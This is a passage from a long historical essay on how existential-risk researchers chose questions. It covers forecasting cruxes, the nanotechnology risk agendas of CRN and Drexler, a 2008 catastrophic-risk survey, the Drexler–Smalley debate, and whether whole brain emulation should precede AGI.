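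The two groups disagreed much less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing, which, according to Bostrom's argument, strongly affects which questions are urgent.

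A funder may not need to settle the dispute. If a precaution is worth funding whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, the median members of both groups should support it, and finding out which group is right would not change the decision. If a precaution is worth funding only when the risk exceeds 5%, finding out would matter a great deal, but the answer to a typical question due to resolve by 2030 would probably not move either group across that threshold.

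### Asking AI models for the questions

More recently, researchers from the University of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute have tested whether AI models can find informative questions. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, took 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket and asked eight models to propose, for each one, a smaller question that would be settled within a particular 30-day period. If *p* is the probability of the main event beforehand and *p*′ is the probability after the smaller question has an answer, the value of the smaller question is

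*H*(*p*) − E[*H*(*p*′)],

where *H* is the uncertainty in bits and E is the average over possible answers. Since only one answer ever comes true, the researchers couldn't calculate this for individual questions. They estimated an average for each model from how far the betting odds moved when its questions resolved.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking moments at random gave 0.007, and picking the biggest movement in each period with hindsight gave the maximum, 0.129. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. More capable models generally did better, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores are probably out of date. Other news may have caused some of the price movements.

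The wording of a question could greatly affect how much its answer moved the odds. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, bettors on Polymarket traded on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The first question was answered on 25 October, when police arrested two people and the odds moved by 0.135 bits. The second was answered four days later, when prosecutors brought charges, but traders had already reacted to the arrests and the odds moved by only 0.002 bits.

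## How nanotechnology risks became a research agenda

Drexler gave the early existential risk researchers a way to make progress on questions about the dangers of machines that don't exist yet. Such questions can seem hopeless, however important they are, because nobody can test the machines. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler worked out what molecular assemblers could do if somebody built them. According to Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), he aimed to estimate the boundary between what seems likely to be possible in the future and what doesn't.

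### Engineering ahead of the tools

Drexler's method is called exploratory engineering. An exploratory engineer uses the known laws of physics to work out what a machine could do if someone had the tools to make it, without requiring, as ordinary engineers do, that a factory can make it soon and at a reasonable price. In a famous precedent from 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used Newton's mechanics to show that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach orbit, 54 years before anyone launched a satellite.

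The designer chooses crude parts that are easy to analyse and leaves wide margins for error to keep the conclusions reliable. If the crude design would work, later engineers who know more should be able to do at least as well, so the design sets a lower limit on what is physically possible.

Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, reasoned this way about speed. A scanning probe microscope, a laboratory instrument that can move single atoms with a fine tip, might weigh 2 kg and place ten carbon atoms a second. Each atom has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg, so the microscope would need 10²⁵ seconds to put down its own mass in carbon, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. But a tool's mass falls with the cube of its length *L*, and smaller parts work faster, roughly in inverse proportion to their length. The time *t* that a tool needs to make its own mass therefore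 follows

*t* ∝ *L*⁴.

Shrinking the microscope a millionfold, from 10 cm to 100 nanometres, divides the time by 10²⁴, to 10 seconds. An arithmetic error makes Phoenix's own totals ten times larger, but it is too small to change his conclusion. He thought even 10,000 seconds would be fast enough for a worthwhile technology, since an inkjet printer takes about that long to print its own weight in ink.

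The same example shows the method's limits. The tiny tool would have to place ten million atoms a second, about ten times the rate of the fastest known enzymes. Its tip would only have to move at about 2 metres a second, so mechanics is no obstacle. But scaling laws can't settle whether the right chemical reaction would happen at the tip each time.

Phoenix also estimated that a primitive nanofactory might build another one twice as big in less than a day. Thirty doublings would multiply its size about a billion times, if the materials and energy held out. He and Treder therefore thought powerful new products might arrive too quickly for sensible policymaking. They believed people had to answer the important questions before the first nanofactory worked, because a few weeks later it could be too late.

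Exploratory engineering can't show whether or when anyone will build the machine it describes. A design may obey every law of physics, yet there may be no affordable way to develop it from what laboratories can do today. Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, a chapter of a popular book, warns readers not to treat its sketches as "hard-and-fast predictions". Another chapter, *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, nevertheless argues that in a competitive world, people will almost surely develop any fairly cheap technology with enormous commercial, medical and military uses. This claim is about human behavior, so evidence for it has to come from history and economics.

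CRN also made forecasts that Phoenix's scaling arguments did not establish, even if all of those arguments were correct. In August 2003, he saw "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades and thought it might take only one, as quoted in Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003).

### Thirty studies at once

CRN turned these concerns into the fullest early agenda for the subject, *Thirty Essential Nanotechnology Studies*. According to MERLOT's *Nanotechnology*, an entry in an online catalogue of teaching materials, it has five groups of studies:

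1. Fundamental theory
2. Possible technological capabilities
3. Bootstrapping, or how to get from present tools to a machine that can build more machines
4. What the products could do
5. Policy

The order makes sense because the later groups depend on the earlier ones. Officials can't write good rules for products until they know what the products are, and there will be no products if the chemistry doesn't work. CRN still urged that the studies run in parallel, because its preliminary conclusions pointed to a crisis.

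In *Does 10% = Halfway?*, Treder (2005) explained why preparation was urgent. People had to understand the risks, then make policy, then design institutions and create them, including international ones, which move slowly. He guessed that this could easily take twenty years, while the technology might arrive in ten or fifteen.

The extra cost of doing the studies in parallel depends on how likely molecular manufacturing is to be possible. Suppose each of the five groups of studies costs one unit and the first will show correctly whether the technology can work. If the probability that it can work is *q*, doing the groups in order has an expected cost of 1 + 4*q*, because a negative result makes the other four unnecessary. Doing them all at once always costs 5. Someone who puts *q* at 95% pays an expected 0.2 units extra to save years of waiting, while someone who puts it at 20% pays 3.2 extra,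 for a total nearly three times the expected cost of going in order. CRN's advice to work in parallel was therefore reasonable mainly for people who shared its confidence that the technology was possible.

Phoenix set out some of the technical questions in more detail for a US National Academies committee that was preparing a review for Congress. One was how small a mechanical part can be before thermal noise or quantum effects make it useless. Textbook physics gives part of the answer. Heat makes a part held in place with stiffness *k* at temperature *T* stray by about √(*k*_B*T*/*k*) in each direction, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre allows a wobble of about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A part held a hundred times less stiffly wobbles by about 0.2 nanometres, which is more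 than that distance. Stiff materials such as diamond are therefore attractive for placing single atoms, and it is much harder to see how a soft machine made of protein or DNA could do it.

Phoenix also asked how to design such parts to work reliably despite thermal noise and the forces between surfaces, a question he believed nobody had studied. He had a partial answer for larger systems, in which some parts are bound to fail. Eight devices with one spare are more reliable as a group than a single device, provided each has less than a 3% chance of failing. If each has a 1% chance, the group fails about 0.34% of the time, and engineers can add spares in the same way at higher levels. Phoenix also wanted researchers to compare the possible routes to molecular manufacturing by the effort needed to develop each one, the speed and cost of the resulting factory, and the quality of its products.

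CRN openly stated two of its criteria, stakes and neglect. It said the technology had "largely unexpected transformational power" and that nobody had studied the issues adequately. It defined the subject narrowly when judging neglect. In 2005, businesses and environmental groups were calling for governments to spend 10% of their nanotechnology budgets on environmental, health and safety risks, such as the toxicity of very small particles. Treder supported the research but said it would cover only half of the important questions. When the US National Science Foundation published a report on responsible nanotechnology, Treder responded in *NSF Misses the Point on Nanotechnology* that its answers were "worse than wrong" because they addressed a different subject.

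CRN also claimed that the technical questions could be answered. In a press release (Treder 2005, *Molecular Manufacturing*), Phoenix says the technical studies "can and should be initiated today". It is less clear why CRN expected useful answers about policy, which depend on how governments would react to machines they had never seen. CRN also called all thirty studies essential and recommended them together, which gave little help to a funder who could afford only three. That funder would have needed to know which answers were most likely to change somebody's decision.

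### From runaway replicators to weapons

At first, the most famous danger was an accident called grey goo. *Engines of Creation* warned that artificial replicators might outcompete living things, just as early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines. In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast such replicators could consume the biosphere. Breaking down living matter releases heat, which would reveal fast replicators. A swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. Freitas concluded that careful monitoring could detect an outbreak early enough to fight it.

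His analysis made grey goo seem less sudden and unstoppable, but the defence depended on someone keeping watch and having the means to respond. It also left open who might release the replicators. In 2002, Bostrom ranked deliberate release first on his list of sudden disasters and accidental grey goo only sixth. Engineers could prevent accidents, for example by making the machines depend on a chemical not found in nature, or by designing them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. A person who wanted to destroy the world would leave those safeguards out. Bostrom added that the distinction between accidental and deliberate release might blur in practice, because armies could push the technology into uses that made serious accidents hard to avoid.

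Phoenix and Drexler went further in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-floating replicators. A desktop factory full of simple robot arms would be more practical, and an arm removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb taken out of its socket. To become grey goo, a machine would also have to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry complete blueprints and turn random chemicals into usable parts. Combining these abilities would take a great deal of engineering, and the result would have almost no commercial or military value.

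In an early 2005 interview with Rocky Rawstern, editor of the newsletter *NanoNews-Now*, CRN's founders said that non-replicating weapons would be easier to build than self-replicating machines and more likely to attract investment. They therefore wanted people to think about dangerous nanotechnology in terms of military competition and arms control. Open Philanthropy later named new kinds of drones as an especially worrying possibility, along with uranium centrifuges that would be much easier to make.

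In his 2002 paper, Bostrom had already described two ways an arms race might go wrong. Each side might have an overriding reason to keep building weapons, or an overriding reason to strike first. Exponential manufacturing could produce both situations. If two countries could double their arsenals every day, a ten-day lead would mean about a thousand times as many weapons. The leading country would be tempted to use its advantage before it disappeared, and the country behind might attack before the gap became hopeless.

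This change in the ranking of dangers also changed which questions were useful. The Foresight Institute had already written safety rules for engineers, which can help prevent accidents but do little to stop a government that wants weapons. To deal with that danger, people would need to know whether inspectors could find a hidden nanofactory, or whether the makers of nanofactories could restrict them to harmless products, as Drexler suggested. In *Nano-solutions for the 21st century*, Drexler and Pamlin (2013) recommended open international development, partly because rivals working separately might surprise one another with new military abilities.

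The case against worrying about accidents is strong if designers behave as Phoenix and Drexler expected. Their paper showed that nobody needs to build a dangerous replicator, but it couldn't rule out someone building one anyway, and Phoenix thought somebody would probably try to make grey goo eventually. He and Drexler gave that risk low priority because they expected other dangers to be more likely and to come sooner.

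### The 2008 survey

FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey of the participants, who gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Most participants were experts on subjects such as asteroids, nuclear weapons and biological weapons. The median answers for some of the risks were as follows.

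| Cause of death before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants' median estimate for the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. They ranked nanotechnology weapons level with AI as the most likely cause, and ten times as likely as a nanotechnology accident. By 2008, then, a wider group also ranked misuse above accidents.

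The survey is weak evidence about the actual probabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with a grain of salt, and they didn't publish the number of respondents. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was higher for nanotechnology weapons than for all wars combined, which makes sense only if participants expected much of the danger to come from terrorists or others acting outside a war. The answers also weren't independent of the people who had promoted the subject. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited and which came out the same year, had a chapter on nanotechnology by Phoenix and Treder.

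The question combined two uncertainties that a research agenda needs to separate. One person who answered 5% might have been certain that the weapons would exist by 2100 but thought they were unlikely to kill everyone. Another might have thought there was a 10% chance that the weapons would exist and a 50% chance that they would cause extinction if they did. The second person would have much more reason to ask first whether the technology is possible.

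### Smalley's objections

In their 1995 report for the research organisation RAND, *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, Nelson and Shipbaugh called for a careful and objective assessment of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the best-known argument over it was a public quarrel.

In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley raised two problems that became known as fat fingers and sticky fingers. A chemical reaction involves several atoms around the place where a bond forms. To control them all, an assembler would need many manipulators, and they wouldn't fit into a space about a nanometre across. The atoms would also stick to the manipulators instead of coming off in the right place.

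Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them bond, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells. In letters published by *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would guide molecules mechanically, without water or enzymes. Smalley thought this ignored how chemistry works, since pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended.

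Phoenix noted that a researcher named Oyabu had removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back using only mechanical force, so the "sticky fingers" problem does not always prevent a tool from releasing an atom. But Oyabu had not reported building a pattern of several atoms, and a factory would need a large set of reliable reactions. Smalley's objections apply more strongly to a universal assembler that could make almost anything, an idea that readers took from *Engines of Creation*, than to a nanofactory limited to a few materials, which Drexler analysed in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

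Official reviews didn't settle the matter either. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering said they had seen no peer-reviewed evidence that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy notes that their report spent only two pages on the idea and cited little besides the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the chemist George Whitesides. The US National Academies gave it four pages in 2006. Their committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such factories, or the range of reactions they could use. It described his questions as "currently outside the mainstream" of conventional science and engineering, and recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

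The committee's caution about exploratory engineering was fair. Tsiolkovsky could rely on laws of motion that astronomers and engineers had tested for two centuries. Drexler also used accepted physics, but his conclusions depended on long chains of chemical steps that nobody had carried out.

### Open Philanthropy's review

By 2015 some supporters thought the question of feasibility was settled. Pamlin wrote in the preface to the 2013 report with Drexler that the question was no longer whether there would be a nanotechnology revolution. But Open Philanthropy found little consensus even on whether atomically precise manufacturing was possible. Its review was a "shallow investigation", a brief look at whether a subject deserved more work. Nick Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at FHI, prepared it after talking with Drexler, Phoenix and three other scientists.

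The subject did well on two of the three criteria FHI and effective altruists had been using, because the possible harm was very large and few people were working on it. The US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology but had no focused programme on atomically precise manufacturing. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to it, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013.

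The problem was answerability, because Open Philanthropy thought that policy research might have little effect until scientists agreed more about whether the technology was feasible and when it might come, and that it might be better to wait until then. An official who thinks nanofactories are impossible won't prepare for them. A funder could instead pay for meetings and studies to build a consensus, but similar efforts had run into difficulties. The physicist Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. But faster progress might also bring the weapons sooner, and Open Philanthropy couldn't tell whether faster progress would do more good than harm.

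Drexler knew of no technical agenda for making nanotechnology safe that was comparable to those researchers had written for AI. Open Philanthropy found that nanotechnology received little attention, but added that it didn't yet pose a significant risk. More people might start working on the risk if it became more immediate.

CRN and Open Philanthropy drew opposite conclusions from similar uncertainty. CRN wanted to begin everything immediately in case the technology came soon, while Open Philanthropy included waiting and watching among its options. Much of the disagreement depends on how much warning people would get. The people Open Philanthropy consulted thought that, barring a secret government project, dangerous new abilities would be very unlikely to surprise a close observer. But Treder guessed that preparation takes twenty years, and if he was right, a warning ten years ahead would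 come too late. Open Philanthropy listed the length of the warning among its unanswered questions. Studying that question could have helped a funder choose between the two policies without first settling the argument with Smalley.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has built a nanofactory. CRN's forecast dates, originally 2020 and later about 2025, have both passed, though Phoenix's looser forecast runs until 2033.

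By 2015, Drexler had turned to intermediate machines that people might build sooner. At a US Department of Energy workshop that August, he proposed positioning devices that researchers could use with a growing range of chemicals and components (Drexler 2015, *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*). He had described to Open Philanthropy a printer that would be made of biological molecules and work in liquid. It would place material to within about a nanometre, which is too coarse for positioning small molecules. Jones doubted that anyone could get from such soft machines to the stiff, dry factories of *Nanosystems*, though he couldn't rule it out.

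Design work continues on a small scale. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) presents proposals for molecular machines, each with an animation of how it would work. Related fields such as DNA nanotechnology and scanning probe microscopy are much more active. Chemists are also studying how force drives reactions, which bears on Drexler's central assumption. The US NSF Center for the Mechanical Control of Chemistry states that "no predictive guidance exists for reactions under strain or compression" and is using eight test reactions to develop some. This gap suggests that chemists still lack some of the knowledge they would need to judge molecular manufacturing, though the test reactions are not attempts at it.

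Research on nanotechnology risks has become less prominent since 2008. Open Philanthropy, since renamed, still has its 2015 review online with a note that some of it may be outdated. Nobody appears to have carried out CRN's thirty studies as a single programme.

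## Why whole brain emulation was studied

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Robin Hanson (1994) argued that people might learn to copy a brain before they could design an intelligent machine. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing such a machine might be one of the hardest tasks people could attempt. He compared copying a brain to porting software, or moving a program to a new type of computer. A programmer who knows the programming language can port a program without understanding how it works. Similarly, neuroscientists who knew how each synapse or brain cell responds to its neighbours could record all the cells and connections in one brain and run the result on a computer without knowing how the brain produces thought.

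Hanson also liked the subject because he thought he could say something definite about it, unlike most of the future. Uploads, as he called the copied people, would be workers with human abilities, and economists already have theories about workers. He gave the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She and her copies would keep copying until the pay for contract law fell close to that minimum. Total wealth would grow, but anyone living on wages alone would be in trouble, so he advised readers to invest their savings in a wide range of assets.

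### Three parts and eleven levels

FHI took up the subject two years after it opened. It invited specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Hanson took part, as did Robert Freitas, who had calculated how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. Sandberg and Bostrom then combined a paper they had circulated beforehand with the participants' suggestions to make a roadmap for the technology, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008).

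"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" gives several reasons for studying emulation, but existential risk is not among them. Neuroscientists would learn about the brain by trying to copy one. The economic effects of copyable brains could be so large that even a small probability deserved investigation. Individuals might gain backup copies of themselves, and philosophers might get an experimental test of their theories about mind and identity.

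Emulation also looked easier to study than AGI. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the goal was well defined and that people might reach it by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. They divided the work into three parts: scanning a brain, interpreting the images to build a model, and simulating that model with a body and surroundings.

Each part has measurable requirements, and researchers can try the whole process on small animals first. They could train an insect, scan its brain, and check whether the emulated insect still gives the trained response. Sandberg and Bostrom also wanted more discipline than exploratory engineering usually has, so they followed the computer scientist Nick Szabo's proposal that anyone who designs a theoretical technology should list its untested assumptions and suggest experiments to check them.

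The most important assumption behind whole brain emulation was scale separation, the idea that a system's behavior can be predicted without tracking its workings below some level of detail. A computer has this property, because people can work out what a program will do from its bits without following the electric currents. A turbulent fluid doesn't, so nobody can predict the whole flow without simulating its smallest movements. Emulation isn't feasible if the brain also lacks scale separation at every practical level of detail.

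The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list by John Fiala, a workshop participant. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of high-level modules, like those in early AI programs, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9.

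The storage requirement for level 4 shows how the estimates work. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections between them. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 8 bytes for each connection, four to record where it leads and four for its current state. The model therefore needs

10¹⁵ × 8 = 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

or 8,000 terabytes. They found that the amount of memory a dollar could buy was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, and if that continued, 8,000 terabytes would cost $1 million by 2019. A project with $1 billion could afford a thousand times as much memory, which is three tenfold steps, so it could reach any given level 14.4 years sooner.

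| Level | What the model represents | Storage (terabytes) | Year when $1 million would buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | Already possible in 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 2019 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10⁶ | 2029 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 2038 |
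| 10 | Individual molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 |

Because computers were improving so quickly, an estimate ten times too low would put the date wrong by only about five years. Processing power was less certain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would buy enough processing power for level 5 in 2033 based on the trend for supercomputers, or in 2068 based on the trend for ordinary computers.

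These dates estimate only when somebody could afford the hardware to run a finished model. Sandberg and Bostrom recognised that the steps specific to emulation, such as inferring from an image how a synapse behaves, were the hardest to forecast. Few people were working on those steps, and no large industry was paying for them. The roadmap therefore gave fairly precise dates for the hardware but little information about when the model itself could be built. It still gave people who disagreed about emulation specific questions to argue about, such as whether level 4 is detailed enough.

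FHI probably studied emulation in large part because the question was answerable. A small institute could make visible progress on it with a two-day workshop and a report, which would have been much harder with AGI. Choosing questions this way is risky because the answerable part may not be the part that matters most. The workshop left out ethics, personal identity and the effects on society, on the grounds that people could discuss them better once they understood the technology. But the stakes depended largely on the effects on society, particularly on how emulation would change the risk from AGI.

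### Which should come first

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Even if people can't stop a technology forever, they may be able to influence what arrives before it. Bostrom used this reasoning to argue that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, and others later applied it to emulation and AGI.

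Many people thought that emulation should come before AGI. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, reported that in an informal poll at a workshop during the institute's 2009 conference, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. One reason given in Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* is that emulations would have human psychology, which people already know a good deal about. Developers could choose carefully whom to copy and design institutions that gave the copies good incentives. Emulations could also run fast and in large numbers, which would help them monitor less humanlike AI systems.

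The last point assumes that somebody would go on to build those systems. Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, describes emulation as a stage that might help people build safe AI, "not a stable resting point".

Hanson wanted emulation soon for a different reason. If it arrives while computers are slow and expensive, the first emulations will be too, and everyone else will have time to adjust. If it arrives later, when computers are faster and cheaper, the first few dozen people to be copied could run very fast, gain far more experience than anyone copied later, and fill almost every job with billions of copies. Hanson therefore encouraged technologists to help speed up emulation, so that the change would be less sudden and less unequal.

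Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a specialist in computer security, came to a similar conclusion in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013). They thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also argued that much of the danger depends on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation should be comparatively safe, but if processing time is easy to steal, emulation could upset the balance of power between countries. Hanson had imagined the emulations themselves being stolen, so that someone who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves.

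Hanson's economic analysis also weakens the claim that emulations would be safe because they are human. Investors would prefer to lend money to people who were willing to work hard for very little and didn't much mind if a copy of them ended. Those people would make the most copies, and after many rounds of copying, most emulations might have values that few people hold today. This didn't alarm Hanson, but it gave people who were counting on emulations to protect ordinary human values a reason to worry.

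In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that if emulation comes first, people have to survive two dangerous transitions, because AGI will probably follow. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% if AGI comes first. Suppose also that if emulation comes first, its arrival carries a 5% risk, but emulated researchers then help lower the risk from AGI to 10%. The total risk is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, so emulation first is safer. But if the arrival of emulation carried a 12% risk, the total would be 20.8%, slightly worse than going straight to AGI. Bostrom found it very unclear which path was safer. He thought emulation first should appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about how well people would handle AGI without it.

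He also worried about a push for emulation that only partly succeeded. Scientists might learn enough from the attempt to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person, before anyone could copy a whole brain. Such a system might not have human motives, and its builders might understand it less well than one they had designed from scratch. If neuromorphic AI carried a 30% risk in the example, a push that led to it would raise the risk by 10 percentage points, while a push that led to the safer kind of emulation would lower it by 5.5. Assuming the push otherwise made no difference, it would be worthwhile only if it were at least 1.8 times as likely to lead to emulation as to neuromorphic AI.

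Salamon and Muehlhauser's report on a 2011 workshop contained a similar argument against speeding up the technologies needed for emulation. In a LessWrong discussion, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, one reader asked whether the argument also implied that people shouldn't speed up AI designed from scratch. Another participant answered that it did, and that this was a key part of differential technological progress. Small institutes could hardly have slowed either field, but the argument gave them a reason not to campaign for emulation.

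The debate continued but remained unresolved. In March 2019 the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, held a workshop on the subject. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) summarises the workshop. The foundation's chairman, Randal Koene, interviewed Sandberg, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk.

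### Flies, mice and people

By 2023 many people expected AGI sooner than they once had, and this revived interest in emulation. Sandberg and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute chaired a workshop outside Oxford on 22 and 23 May that year. The announcement, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), explains that earlier discussions had usually assumed emulation was a long way off, while forecasts for AGI had been very uncertain. People had not agreed on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would speed up AGI without making it safer. Some people now wondered whether a large effort could produce emulations in time to help, which Foresight Institute called a possible "re-ordering" of technologies. However, if AGI was closer, there was also less time to develop emulation first.

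Scanning and interpretation have improved greatly since the roadmap. The first connectome, a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, was of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that it cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent projects on young zebrafish. In September 2026 an international group published the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 166,700 neurons. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it is the largest whole-brain connectome so far. AI helped assemble the images, but the reconstruction still took 44 person-years of work.

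Mammals are much harder. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. Imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. AI may make the checking much cheaper, but even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

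In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, demonstrated a model of a fly's brain connected to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the simulated fly walking and grooming its antennae under the control of 139,255 simulated neurons, at roughly level 4 of the roadmap. The model can't form memories, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom's milestone for emulating an invertebrate included learning. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting such an emulation immediately.

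Emulation is difficult partly because a connectome comes from a dead brain. It shows which cells connect, but very little about how the connections change with experience. Electron microscopes reveal few of the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They also say that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, a question Sandberg and Bostrom listed among the main uncertainties in 2008.

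The roadmap's calculations have held up better than its guess about the obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a lack of computing power and of money for scanning facilities was most likely to hold back large simulations, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit. Hardware was the easiest part to forecast in 2008 because a large industry was already improving it, which also made it less likely to hold emulation back.

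Whole brain emulation remains neglected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and no more than 5,000 including related fields. They recommend collecting complete data on a few small animals to learn which details matter, while other teams develop cheaper tools for mammals.

Some larger projects have a different aim. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to collect data over five years and train a model of the human brain on it, and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A trained model might predict a brain's activity without working the way the brain does, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very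 well, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one.

The roadmap mentioned that AI might overtake emulation, and most people who compare the two now expect this. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, puts human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues in detail that AGI will come first. It predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Many of its calculations were done with the AI model Claude.

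The essay estimates that even a superintelligence would probably need at least a year to produce a human emulation, because much of the work is physical. Preparing a brain chemically takes several weeks. Scanning destroys the brain, so nobody can go back for anything important the scan misses, and the developers would want to succeed with mice first. Funding the work earlier wouldn't shorten this stage by much.

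The first emulations would also be expensive to run. The essay estimates that each would need tens of thousands of advanced AI chips and 3,000 to 5,000 terabytes of memory, fairly close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 8,000. If each needed 20,000 chips, 1% of the world's expected supply at the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulated people, a very small workforce for overseeing the development of superintelligence.

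If these estimates are roughly right, learning whether it would be safer for emulation to come before AGI now has almost no value for a funder, because no affordable amount of money would change which comes first. The argument against promoting emulation, that it could lead to brain-inspired AI, is also weaker now. The same author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring AGI forward by only about a day. A long international halt to AI development could make both arguments important again.

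Other reasons for studying emulation don't depend on which technology comes first. The author leaves open whether emulations could be useful long after AGI, for example as evidence of what people really value. Doctors might test treatments on an emulated brain, and neuroscientists could use one for experiments that would be impossible in a living animal. Sandberg and Bostrom put this use in neuroscience near the top of their 2008 list.

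## How artificial general intelligence became the main subject

The Singularity Institute worked on AGI from its founding, initially aiming to build it as soon as possible. Timelines Wiki records that from 2000 to 2006 the institute gave its main purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology. He had written in 1999 that he didn't care whether such a machine arrived immediately or in ten thousand years, provided humanity survived to build it.

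### A race against nanotechnology

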